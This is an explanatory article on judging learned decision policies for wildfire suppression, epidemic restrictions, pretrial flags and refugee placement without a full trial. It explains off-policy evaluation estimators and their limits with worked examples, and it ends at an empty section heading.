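# Evaluating learned decision policies for public agencies before they are used

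## Why public agencies cannot simply try a learned policy

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For example, a fire service might fight every fire that starts near a town, and a health ministry might close schools once cases pass a certain number. A learned policy is one that a computer found by optimising a stated objective over past data or simulations. Researchers have proposed learned policies for fighting wildfires, setting restrictions during epidemics, and deciding who gets a scarce service.

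The usual way to test whether a new rule is better than the old one is to apply it to randomly chosen cases and compare the results. This works well for some public decisions, but for others the trial would take longer than the careers of the people running it, or would put a town at risk. Officials then have to judge the policy from indirect evidence, which can mislead them in subtle ways.

### One fire, two choices

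When lightning starts a fire in a US national forest, the manager can send crews to put it out or let it burn itself out. *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017) formulates this choice as a mathematical problem for part of the Deschutes National Forest in Oregon, which illustrates the basic terms.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here it consists of 13 variables for each of about a million small patches of land. The *action* is to suppress the fire or let it burn. Officials rarely see the whole state. In an epidemic, for example, they see test results and hospital admissions but have to guess how many people are infected.

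The policy assigns an action to each state. In this model, the action for each new fire depends on four things: whether rain or snow will probably end it within eight days anyway, how much of the forest carries heavy fuel, how dry conditions are, and how close the date is to the start or end of the fire season. The researchers chose the eight-day limit after talking to land managers, and the computer searches for the best cut-offs for the other three. A policy can also give probabilities instead of a single action, such as "suppress seven times in ten", which is useful to analysts who want to learn from past decisions.

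To search for the best cut-off points, the computer needs a *reward function*, a formula that gives each outcome a numerical score. McGregor and colleagues built theirs from five parts: the cost of fighting the fire, revenue from timber, how far the vegetation is from an official restoration target, the number of smoky days, and how well the forest suits hikers and campers. Someone has to choose the parts and their weights, and a timber company would choose differently from a homeowner.

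Rewards arrive over many years, so the formula for a policy's *value* adds them up, on average over everything that chance might bring:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the next, and so on for h steps. E means the average, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The choice of the discount factor γ can reverse a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that putting out today's fire costs $1 million but leaves fuel that causes a $5 million fire in 20 years, while letting it burn does $2 million of damage now and none later. If γ is 0.96 a year, the future fire counts as about $2.2 million, so suppression costs $3.2 million in total and the manager should let the fire burn. If γ is 0.90, the future fire counts as about $0.6 million, so suppression costs $1.6 million and the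 manager should put the fire out. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that discounting amounts to planning over roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 25 years in the first case and 10 in the second.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is a family of methods that learn a policy for a series of decisions by maximising total reward. The algorithm repeatedly observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It has to explore, which means taking some actions whose results it cannot yet predict. McGregor and colleagues instead used a general-purpose optimiser that tried out whole sets of cut-off points and searched for better ones. An official deciding whether to trust the resulting policy faces much the same problem with either method.

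Reinforcement learning has done best where programs can practice easily and without doing harm. One success that Gazi and colleagues describe is a program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained entirely in simulation, where crashes do no real damage.

### What a learned policy would decide

When several fires burn at once, fire agencies must decide which crews to send where, as well as whether to suppress each fire or let it burn. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (Boussioux, 2026) combines a statistical model of how fires spread under different levels of suppression with a mathematical program that assigns the crews, using optimisation without RL. On a smaller scale, *Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* (2026) presents an RL agent that learns to fight simulated fires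 by helicopter.

For epidemics, the typical learned policy sets the level of restrictions. Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, reviewed 13 studies of this kind. In most, the algorithm chooses among a few levels, from no restrictions to full lockdown, and updates its choice daily, every few days or weekly. Eleven of the 13 reward functions balance epidemic severity against social or economic harm. One study instead limited the number of weeks schools could close and had its algorithm choose when to close them in each British district.

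The third setting is the allocation of scarce services. Epidemics produce many such problems, and *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) surveys policies that distribute vaccines, tests and ventilators. The problem also arises outside emergencies. ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, and a learned policy chooses which of those who might stop listening will get a phone call from staff. According to *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025), the programme had 200,000 mothers enrolled and enough staff for 1,000 live calls a week.

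### What stands in the way of a trial

*How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) reports that the United States had 77,850 wildfires in 2025. The few that become disasters do much of the harm, but none may occur during a trial. Suppose that a region has a catastrophic fire in one year out of 20 on average, and that a new policy would double the risk. A ten-year trial would still have about a 35 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe, and officials might well conclude that the policy was safe. The rarity of these fires also makes alternatives to a trial less reliable. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warns that the shortage of historical data on rare events may limit the use of AI to forecast extreme wildfires.

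Trying a policy can also cause harm that nobody can undo. In 2011 the US Forest Service let a fire in northern Minnesota burn for several weeks, until it flared out of control. Controlling it took 23 million dollars and nearly 1,000 firefighters, according to Claims Journal's *Forest Service Gets More Aggressive on Small Fires* (2012). If an experimenter had assigned that fire to a "let burn" group, the assignment could not have been reversed. RL adds to the danger if it learns while in use, because exploration means taking some actions that may prove bad. Bolshov and Chumachenko call real-world experimentation with epidemic restrictions "impractical or unethical".

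Some effects of a policy also take decades to appear. Putting out a fire protects timber and air quality this summer but leaves more fuel for a later fire, which is why McGregor and colleagues used a 100-year planning horizon. A real trial of that length would need comparable forests kept under two different policies for a century, and actual policies do not last that long. Until 2026, US federal firefighters could let some wildfires burn when weather and staffing allowed. On April 8 of that year, the Interior Secretary told his department to presume full suppression for every wildfire, according to OPB's *New burn bans and Trump's battle with immigration and DEI are impacting forest fires* (2026). Later that month, the U.S. Forest Service's *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026) put every unplanned ignition on national forest land under a full suppression strategy.

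Another obstacle is that some decisions, like those orders, cover a whole country at once. When an instruction applies to every national forest, none is left under the old rule for comparison. An analyst can compare 2026 with 2025, but the two summers differ in weather and much else. National lockdowns and border closures raise the same problem.

Splitting the country into regions only partly solves the problem, because regions affect one another. Liu and colleagues point out that one region's containment can fail because its neighbour does nothing. In the British school-closure study, a joint policy for 11 closely connected districts in Cornwall and Devon kept infections lower than policies the algorithm had learned for each district separately. If half of those districts followed a new policy and half the old one, infections would spread between the groups and make the policies harder to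 compare. Similarly, a firefighting policy that looks good in its own district may have drawn crews away from the district next door.

Public agencies also commonly have a duty to treat like cases alike. A health ministry would find it hard to defend using a coin toss to close the schools in one town and leave them open in a similar town nearby, however much it might learn. This objection is much weaker when the service is scarce. If only 1,000 calls a week are available for 200,000 mothers, nearly all of them will go without a call that week under any rule, and a lottery is one of the fairer ways to choose who gets one.

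### A matter of degree

The phone calls are about as easy to test as a public policy can be. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly split 9,000 mothers into three equal groups. Two groups each received 300 live calls a week, under different learned schedules, and the third received no live calls. The calls continued for six weeks, and each week the researchers could see whether each mother had listened to a message for more than 30 seconds. A bad choice wasted a call, and calling one mother probably had little effect on whether another listened.

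The 100-year forest policy differs on all of these points. There are few comparable forests, the experimenters will not live to see the results, a mistake can destroy what the policy was meant to protect, and fire and smoke cross boundaries.

Many public decisions are only partly suited to a trial. Agencies assign crews to fires many times each summer and see the results within days or weeks, which favours a trial. But a wrong assignment can lead to deaths, and all the fires share the same crews. An agency might test a learned policy on low-risk fires first, but it would then have to argue that the results carry over to the dangerous ones.

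### The evidence that remains

Where a full trial is out of reach, officials have four main kinds of evidence. Each answers a somewhat different question.

| Evidence | Question it answers | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Past records, with each case reweighted (*off-policy evaluation*) | How would the new policy have done on cases that officials have already decided? | Officials sometimes took the actions that the new policy would take |
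| A predictive model fitted to past cases (*model-based evaluation*) | What results does the model predict for the new policy's choices? | The predictions stay accurate for choices that officials seldom made |
| A *simulator*, a program that generates what would happen under any chosen action | How would the policy do over many simulated years or outbreaks? | Real fires, diseases and people behave enough like the simulated ones |
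| A trial in a milder setting | Does the policy beat current practice on real cases where mistakes are cheap? | The results carry over to the harsher setting |

The conditions in the last column can fail unnoticed, and a change in official policy can make them fail. A season in which crews fight every fire provides no data on what happens when managers let fires burn. If full suppression stays in force, analysts evaluating a let-burn policy will have to rely on records from before 2026 or on a simulator.

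### Official use by late 2026

Fire agencies use AI widely, but mostly to find fires and handle information about them. Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, told Falconer in September 2026 that AI was already part of detection, monitoring and data transfer. Crew-assignment tools like Boussioux's were still research. Fallon thought they could help with decisions, but added, "I don't think we know yet to what degree." He also said fire officials remain in control of strategy. On its *Information Technology* web page, the agency says it is "evaluating options" for machine learning in several areas, including resource deployment. The decision system it lists as a current application gives managers data, fire models and risk analysis, and records their decisions.

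RL for firefighting is at an even earlier stage, and researchers are still building the tools it needs. Slow simulators had severely limited how much training an RL agent could get, so *JaxWildfire* (Çakır, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025) presents a wildfire simulator that runs 6 to 35 times faster than existing software.

Learned policies for epidemic restrictions have not been tested outside simulations either. All 13 studies in Bolshov and Chumachenko's review used simulated outbreaks, where the policies generally beat simple rules and, in some studies, models of what governments had done. The review probably missed some work because its search terms favoured one type of simulation. Bolshov and Chumachenko want researchers and health agencies to try the policies as advisory tools during live outbreaks, which would test them for the first time against real delays in data and real changes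 in behaviour.

Learned policies have gone furthest in allocation. ARMMAN, a charity rather than a government body, has used a learned call schedule since April 2022, and it has reached more than 350,000 mothers. The clearest case of official use is in Greece, where a system nicknamed Eva chose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19 at all 40 of the country's points of entry from August to November 2020. INFORMS, in *Interpretable O.R. for High stakes Decisions*, calls it the first national-scale RL system deployed against the pandemic. Eva handled a *bandit* problem, a simple form of RL in which each action brings a reward and some information but does not change the cases that come next. It therefore did not have to deal with the long chains of consequences that make decisions about forests and lockdowns so hard.

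In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain that Greece let its algorithm, Eva, decide alone how to allocate border tests, a choice it made for tens of thousands of households a day. Eva only made recommendations on the rarer and more consequential decision of whether to require a negative test before arrival from everyone coming from a particular country, because officials wanted room to consider other things. To evaluate Eva, its designers used its own test records to estimate how many infected travellers other testing rules would have caught, rather than running those rules alongside it.

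## Estimating a new policy's results by reweighting past decisions

The evaluation of Eva, Greece's border-testing system, used *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the value of a proposed policy from records of decisions under a past policy. Each record must include the situation, the action officials took and the result. Ideally, it also includes the probability that officials would take that action, because the basic method divides by that probability.

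Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's average result over future cases. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, distinguish asking whether new patients will do better under a different treatment from asking whether one particular patient would have survived. Answering the second question requires a model of the chance events in that patient's case. Likewise, a fire agency can use off-policy evaluation to estimate whether letting more fires burn would reduce costs on average, but not to establish whether the 2011 Minnesota fire would have stayed small if crews had attacked it immediately.

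### Letting 100 fires stand for 1,000

Suppose managers responded to 1,000 similar fires at random, with a 90 percent chance of suppressing each one and a 10 percent chance of letting it burn. The numbers here and in the examples below are invented. The proposed policy lets every fire burn, so only the 100 or so fires that managers let burn provide direct evidence about its results. Because each fire had a one-in-ten chance of being left to burn, the analyst counts each of these 100 fires ten times.

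This is *importance weighting*, also known as inverse propensity scoring. The weight of record i is

wᵢ = p(aᵢ | sᵢ) / b(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is the action that officials took, p is its probability under the proposed policy and b is its probability under the past policy. A fire that managers let burn has weight 1/0.1 = 10, and a suppressed fire has weight 0/0.9 = 0. The estimated value is then

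V̂ = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / n

Each fire gets a reward of 1 if it ended without serious damage and 0 otherwise. If managers let exactly 100 fires burn and 80 of them ended well, the estimate is 80 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.80.

The most important condition is *overlap*, which means that in any situation where the proposed policy might take an action, officials must sometimes have taken that action. The analyst must also know the probabilities b, or estimate them well. Those probabilities must depend only on facts in the records. If a manager let fires burn when she could see rain coming, and the records don't mention the rain, letting fires burn would look safer than it is. The decision on one fire must also not affect the result of another, which is doubtful when fires compete for the same crews.

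If all this holds, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. A single estimate can still be well off. Suppose that by luck managers let 110 fires burn instead of 100, and 88 ended well. The success rate is still 80 percent, but the formula gives 880/1,000 = 0.88. The *self-normalised* form avoids this error by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

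V̂ = (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

This gives 880/1,100 = 0.80. The estimate has a small bias, which disappears as records accumulate, but it varies less than the plain formula's. In this example its standard error (typical chance error) is about 0.04, compared with 0.086 for the plain formula. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, found that self-normalised estimates tended to be more accurate in practice, despite the bias.

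The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the reweighted ones:

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

For 100 fires with weight 10, the effective sample size is 1,000²/10,000 = 100. An agency with 1,000 records therefore learns roughly as much about the new policy as it would from records of only 100 fires that it let burn.

Unequal weights can make the loss far worse. Suppose one of the 100 fires started in hot, dry conditions in which managers let only one fire in 1,000 burn. Its weight is 1,000, half the total for all the fires, and the effective sample size drops from 100 to about 4. The proposed policy will then look good or terrible depending on whether that fire went out by itself or destroyed a town.

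### Correcting a prediction with the records

Importance weighting makes no use of the 900 suppressed fires beyond counting them. An alternative is to fit a model that predicts each fire's result from the weather, the fuel and the action, and then average its predictions for the actions that the proposed policy would take. Such predictions have biases of their own, which the next section examines. The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

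V̂ = average of f(sᵢ, proposed action) + average of wᵢ × (rᵢ − f(sᵢ, aᵢ))

Here f is the model's prediction. Suppose the model gives every fire an 85 percent chance of ending well if managers let it burn. In the records, 80 of 100 such fires ended well, five fewer than the model predicts. The correction is 10 × (−5) / 1,000 = −0.05, so the estimate is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. In the lucky case of 110 fires, it is 0.795, where the plain formula gave 0.88. The weights now multiply only the model's errors, so chance variation in the number of let-burn fires affects the estimate much less.

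The estimator is called doubly robust because its estimate is unbiased if either the model's predictions are unbiased or the weights are correct (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2025, *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*). If both are wrong, the estimate may be biased. The estimator also still needs overlap. If managers never let a fire burn, the records contain no outcomes that could correct the model's predictions about letting fires burn, so the analyst has only those predictions to rely on.

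### A value that the policy will probably exceed

An official considering replacing the current policy may care less about the best estimate of the new policy's value than about how bad the new policy could be. A high-confidence lower bound is a figure that the policy's true value will exceed with, say, 95 percent confidence.

One simple bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages that holds for any pattern of results within a known range. In the fire example, each weighted reward lies between 0 and 10, so the 95 percent lower bound is

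0.80 − 10 × √(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.41

Suppose the current policy scores 0.70. The let-burn policy has a higher estimated score, 0.80, but its bound is low enough that it could be much worse. In a case this simple, the analyst can get a tighter bound by treating the 100 let-burn fires as a separate sample. That bound is 0.68, still below 0.70. With 1,000 let-burn fires, it would have been 0.76, high enough to justify the change.

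The range in this calculation depends on the largest possible weight, so a single rare action can make the bound useless. In 2015 Philip Thomas and colleagues published a method that reduces this problem by capping very large weighted rewards. If rewards are never negative, capping cannot raise their average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. However, capping discards some of the evidence in the policy's favour.

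*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, suggests that a new policy is safe to deploy when the interval for its estimated value is narrow and centred above the past policy's value. Requiring the bottom of the interval to be above the past policy's value is a stricter test, and a more sensible one where mistakes could do serious harm. If the past policy's value is 0.70, an interval from 0.65 to 0.85 is centred above it but includes values at which the new policy would do worse.

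### Why long sequences run out of records

The fires so far have been separate cases. When today's decision changes the fuel available for the next fire, the analyst has to evaluate whole sequences of decisions. The weight of a sequence is the product of the ratios for all its decisions, as *PERRY* (2025), a paper on confidence intervals for off-policy evaluation, sets out:

w = [p(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × [p(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂)] × … × [p(aₕ | sₕ) / b(aₕ | sₕ)]

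These products grow very quickly. Suppose the proposed policy always picks the same action, and past officials, choosing at random, picked that action half the time. The chance that they matched the policy on all 20 decisions in a sequence is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. An analyst who wanted 100 matching sequences would need records of about 105 million sequences. If officials matched the policy only 10 percent of the time, as in the fire example, 1,000 sequences of just three decisions would contain about one match.

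Analysts can preserve some information by weighting each reward only for the decisions made up to that point, since a decision in year 10 cannot affect the damage in year 2. But this helps little when estimating damage in year 80 of a 100-year forest plan, because the weight must still account for 80 years of decisions.

A better formula would not remove the problem in general. In 2016, Nan Jiang and Lihong Li showed that when results can depend on the entire history of a case, the lowest possible error for an unbiased estimator can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

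Progress therefore depends on assuming that the whole history does not matter. *Fitted Q-evaluation* assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. It estimates a function Q(s, a), the total reward from taking action a in state s and following the proposed policy from then on. It does so in rounds, starting from zero:

Qₖ(s, a) ≈ average of r + γQₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state in the record and a′ is the action the proposed policy would take there. Each round is an ordinary prediction problem that extends the estimate one decision further ahead.

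For example, suppose that a forest has either heavy or light fuel. In the records, a fire that managers let burn costs $3 million on average in heavy fuel and $1 million in light fuel, and leaves light fuel in both cases. Without discounting, the estimated cost for a forest that starts with heavy fuel is $3 million after the first round. The second round adds the next fire, which brings the total to $4 million, and after 20 rounds the total is $22 million. The analyst needed only records of single fires in each type of fuel, not records of a forest in which managers let 20 fires in a row burn.

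This advantage depends on records that include the proposed action in every kind of state that the policy would lead to, and on a description of the state that leaves out nothing important. The prediction model must also be flexible enough to fit the target in every round, a condition called *Bellman completeness*. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) explain in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* that errors can otherwise grow from round to round. The model fits best in the situations that the past policy often produced, but the next round relies on its predictions in the situations that the proposed policy would produce.

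Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade proved in 2021 that this danger applies to any method, not just fitted Q-evaluation. They constructed problems in which the value of every policy is an exact linear function of known features and the records cover those features well, but any method still needs a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a worst-case result, so fitted Q-evaluation may work well for a particular forest. But an agency cannot assume that it will just because the records look varied and the model looks suitable.

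Van der Laan and Kallus avoid the long products in a different way. They estimate how much more often the proposed policy would produce each combination of state and action than the past policy did, so each record needs one ratio instead of a product of many. A version for incomplete records counts only the rewards the policy would earn before it first reached a combination the records do not cover. If rewards are never negative, the result is a lower bound on the policy's value. Firefighting costs are negative rewards, so an analyst would first have to add a constant to make each year's reward at least zero. This version also shows how much of the policy's future course the records cover, which officials would want to know about a 100-year plan.

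### When the agency has followed a fixed rule

All the methods so far need overlap. Public agencies' records often have none, because agencies keep their decisions transparent and consistent by following fixed rules, such as the eligibility rule for SNAP, the US food-aid programme. Under such a rule, every action other than the one it prescribes has a probability of exactly zero, and importance weighting would require dividing by that zero. Collecting more records under the same rule would not help.

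In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied a rule of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment is a scoring system that helps judges decide whether to release someone before trial and on what terms. It adds up points for factors such as age, the current charge and past convictions. One of its outputs is a flag for elevated risk of a new violent crime, raised at four points or more.

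The data came from an experiment covering 1,891 cases. The judge saw the assessment in 948 of them, chosen at random, but the scores themselves were not randomised. Everyone with four points got a flag, and no one with three points did.

Their method uses the actual results wherever a new rule would agree with the old one. Where the rules disagree, it works out the full range of results that are compatible with the records and with an assumption about how the unseen cases resemble the seen ones. It then chooses the rule whose worst case is best compared with the existing rule:

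choose π to maximise the smallest possible value of V(π) − V(existing rule)

Keeping the existing rule always scores zero, so the method changes the rule only if even the worst case is at least as good as keeping it. The researchers set the confidence level at 80 percent to allow for the limited number of cases. The method protects against doing worse than the existing rule only if their assumption about the unseen cases is correct.

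For the flag, the researchers assumed that the effect of showing a judge the assessment could change by only a limited amount from one point total to the next. They set that limit by multiplying the largest change in the data by a safety factor between 1 and 10. Among people without a flag, the effect hardly changed as points increased, so the researchers could extrapolate it to people with higher scores. Among people with a flag, the effect jumped between five and six points, so the limit allowed almost any effect from flagging people with fewer than four points. The data could therefore support flagging fewer people, but gave little basis for flagging more.

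Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the county could raise the threshold from four points to six, which would reduce the number of people flagged by 95 percent. This held even with the largest safety factor, as long as officials considered a new violent crime no more than seven times as bad as raising a flag. With a safety factor of 3, the method kept the existing threshold once that ratio reached 13. The researchers declined to choose the ratio because it depends on what society values.

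The judge's behaviour helps to explain the result. Seeing the assessment made the judge over 30 percentage points more likely to require cash bail from people with more than four points. But among those with five points, seeing the assessment did not reduce violent crime enough to match the increase in cash bail.

The data were uninformative about most other parts of the system. The scores for missing a court date and for committing any new crime each have six levels, and the records varied too little to show what would happen if the county calculated them differently. For the bail recommendation, the researchers could identify effects only in a middle range of scores. Only three of the people in that range with a new-crime score of 3 had received a recommendation for cash bail. The method did not change any of these rules, but the researchers stress that this does not mean the rules are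 good.

The flag result is also limited because the analysis assigned a cost to the flag instead of to the judge's decision to demand bail. When the researchers included the cost of the judge's decisions, the results were too uncertain to show any reliable improvement.

Actions that nobody has taken pose a similar problem. Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, propose trying the new policy briefly, then using old records to predict its long-term result from what happens in the trial. In simulated treatment of HIV and sepsis, the first 10 percent of the full period was enough to predict accurately whether the new policy would beat the old one.

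The method assumes that cases with the same early history have the same expected future under both policies. This may be reasonable for a patient who has already started to recover, but it is much less reasonable for a forest, where managers will keep making different decisions for decades after the trial ends.

### Tests against known answers

To measure these methods' accuracy, researchers need cases where they know the policy's true value. Voloshin and colleagues used eight simulated tasks, including small grids and a racing game, with between 2 and 1,000 decisions per sequence. They ran each proposed policy 10,000 times to get its true value, then compared estimates from 33 methods with that value.

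No method was consistently the best. The most successful one, which combined fitted Q-evaluation with importance weighting, came close to the best result in only 30 percent of the conditions. Fitted Q-evaluation alone did so in 23.7 percent, and the best method that relied purely on weighting did so in 4.7 percent. All the methods, especially those that used weights, performed worse when sequences were long or when the past and proposed policies differed greatly.

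A more recent benchmark is closer to the allocation of phone calls or vaccines. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tested policies that score everyone and serve the highest-scoring people until the budget runs out. Each person receives one decision, so importance weighting does not involve long products of weights. On the data with known true values, the typical error of importance weighting was 5.7 percent of the true value, compared with 3.0 percent for the doubly robust estimator and 2.9 percent for a predictive model alone.

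The model's advantage depended on its quality. When Li replaced it with a cruder one on data with complex patterns, the model's error rose from 3.6 to 9.9 percent, worse than importance weighting. The doubly robust estimator's error rose only from 3.7 to 4.9 percent, which is a good reason to prefer that estimator when nobody is sure how good the model is.

Li also varied how closely the past policy resembled the proposed one:

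| How past officials chose whom to serve | Effective sample size, as a share of records | Conditions in which importance weighting missed by more than 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Using the proposed policy's own scores | 56% | 8% |
| Using a different learned score | 42% | 13% |
| Using an unrelated score | 19% | 32% |

A low effective sample size was a useful warning sign in these tests. Li set a warning threshold at 36 percent of the number of records, added a second check for missing overlap, and applied both to simulated data not used to set them. Importance-weighting estimates were off by more than 10 percent in 52 percent of the flagged conditions and 7 percent of the others.

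However, an agency should not copy the 36 percent figure. In another set of tests, with far more records, the estimates were off by less than 10 percent in every condition. The warning sign was also poor at ranking proposed policies against a single set of records, which is the comparison an agency would usually want to make.

In all these results, the estimators used the true probabilities of past decisions. When Li estimated the probabilities from the records instead, the share of conditions in which importance weighting missed by more than 10 percent rose from 6 percent to between 37 and 63 percent. The effective sample size could also be misleading. If an analyst assumes that officials had the same chance of serving everyone, all the matching records get the same weight and the effective sample size is just the number of matches. In Li's tests, matches were most common where the true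 probabilities were most extreme, so the riskiest estimates had the largest effective sample sizes. An agency that randomises some of its decisions can avoid these problems by recording the probabilities at the time.

The doubly robust estimator was almost unaffected by the estimated probabilities. Voloshin and colleagues, by contrast, had found that poor probability estimates could make combined methods worse than simple predictive ones. The difference may be due to sequence length, since errors in the probabilities multiply over many decisions and each of Li's cases involved only one.

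Li's benchmark is the work of a single independent researcher, and it simulated how past officials chose people instead of using an agency's real decisions. It also capped weights at 50, so it provides little evidence about the extreme weights that very rare actions produce.

Real randomised trials provide only a noisy estimate of a policy's true value, though they would seem to offer a more realistic test. Li compared the methods on three trials. In all three, a weighting or doubly robust method did best when the comparison figure came from the same people as the estimates, and the predictive model did best when it came from different people. The noise in the comparison figure was larger than the differences between the methods.

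### Choosing among estimators

An agency will not know the true value of its proposed policy, so it cannot choose a method by checking which estimate comes closest. As rules of thumb, Voloshin and colleagues suggest weighting for short sequences where the past and proposed policies are similar, fitted Q-evaluation where the policies differ greatly or results depend heavily on chance, and combined methods where the predictive model may be badly wrong.

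Cief and colleagues developed a way to choose an estimation method using the agency's own records, for policies that make one decision per case. The analyst randomly splits the records into two parts, runs each candidate method on one part, and calculates an importance-weighted or doubly robust estimate on the other as a check. After repeating this with many random splits, the analyst picks the method whose estimates were closest to the check on average. On nine real-world datasets, this procedure was more accurate than earlier ways of choosing a method.

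The check can be noisy, but it must be unbiased, so it needs overlap as the methods do. Repeating the splits also cannot correct for unrepresentative records. If the 100 let-burn fires all happened in unusually wet summers, every split will contain the same distortion.

Choosing among fitted functions is harder for sequences of decisions, because the records do not show the total reward that would have followed under the proposed policy. An analyst might instead check whether each prediction agrees with the next reward plus the prediction for the next state. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain that this check can mislead because some of the disagreement is due to chance in what happened next, and the amount varies from one function to another. Chance causes less disagreement for a function that predicts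 nearly the same future reward whether the forest ends up with heavy or light fuel, so that function may score better than the correct one.

Their solution is a kind of tournament that checks whether each function's one-step errors vary with its differences from another function, then selects the function whose worst result in these comparisons is smallest. On simulated control tasks, it was competitive with an earlier tournament and often more accurate on one of the tasks. Its mathematical guarantee is relative to the best candidate, so if all the functions were fitted to let-burn fires from the same few wet summers, the selected one may still be badly wrong about a dry summer.

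## Scoring a policy with a fitted model, and the dispute over refugee placement

*Model-based evaluation* leaves out the doubly robust estimator's correction and reports only the average of the model's predictions:

V̂ = average of f(sᵢ, proposed action)

Scoring a policy with a fitted model is attractive when there are many possible actions. Suppose a resettlement agency has been sending refugees at random to 43 towns of equal size. Only about 23 of every 1,000 refugees will, by chance, have gone to the town a new policy would pick for them, and importance weighting has to rely on those 23. A model gives a prediction for all 1,000, and the average of those predictions usually varies much less from one sample to the next than the importance-weighted estimate does.

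However, the proposed policy often comes from the same predictions. The computer picks the actions with the highest predicted results, and some of those predictions are high only because the model is wrong.

### How choosing the best option inflates its score

Suppose refugees have a 30 percent chance of finding work within three months in each of five towns. The agency doesn't know this, and has records of 50 refugees per town. By luck, 12, 14, 15, 15 and 19 of them found work, so the towns' apparent success rates are 24, 28, 30, 30 and 38 percent. A policy that sends everyone to the last town seems to raise employment by 8 percentage points, but its true effect is zero.

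A different sample would probably have misled the agency in the same way. Each town's estimate is μ + eⱼ, where μ is the true rate and eⱼ is an error that averages zero over many samples. The highest estimate is therefore

μ + max(e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄, e₅)

The largest of the five errors is never smaller than e₁ and is usually larger. Since e₁ averages zero, the largest error must average more than zero. In this example it averages about 7.5 points. With 20 towns the average would be about 12 points, because there are more chances for a lucky record. With five towns and 400 refugees in each, it would be about 2.7 points.

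This upward bias is the *winner's curse*. The name comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's worth tends to win it and pay too much.

Averaging over many people does not remove the bias. If a policy picks a separate town for each combination of age, language and nationality, each choice favours a town with a lucky record for that combination, so the errors all push the total upwards instead of cancelling out.

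*Sample splitting* is a simple solution in the five-town example. An evaluator chooses the town with one set of records and scores it with another. New records for the winning town would show 30 percent on average. This works because each town's estimate is a plain average with no systematic error. But models that make predictions for individual people often have systematic errors, which may recur with a second set of records.

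### An algorithm for placing refugees

In 2018 Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, proposed an algorithm for deciding where in a country refugees should live. A separate model for each location predicts a new arrival's chance of finding work there, based on characteristics such as age, gender, country of origin and language skills. Because families stay together, the algorithm combines its predictions into the chance that at least one family member will find work:

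family's chance = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

For two adults with chances of 30 and 20 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44 percent, assuming that one person's success does not affect the other's. An optimiser then assigns families to locations to maximise the average of these chances.

Each location must receive as many cases as it did in reality, so the algorithm can't send everyone to the strongest labour market. It has to rely on what the researchers call synergies, where a particular kind of refugee does unusually well in a particular place. For example, French-speaking African refugees in Switzerland gained more from their French in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones.

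The US data covered 33,782 working-age refugees whom one large agency resettled between 2011 and 2016. The researchers tested the algorithm on 919 people who arrived in the third quarter of 2016 and had no family or other ties that determined their location. About 34 percent of them were employed after 90 days under their actual placements. The models predicted that 48 percent would have been employed under the algorithm's placements.

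For Switzerland, they used records of 22,159 people who arrived between 1999 and 2013 and tested the algorithm on 888 of the 2013 arrivals. They measured employment at the end of the third calendar year, which the models predicted would rise from 15 to 26 percent. The predicted relative gains were about 41 percent in the United States and 73 percent in Switzerland.

Bansak and colleagues kept the test refugees out of the training data, but the same models chose the placements and produced the 48 and 26 percent figures. They wrote that the algorithm should ideally be tested in a randomised trial.

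### A setting in which no placement could help

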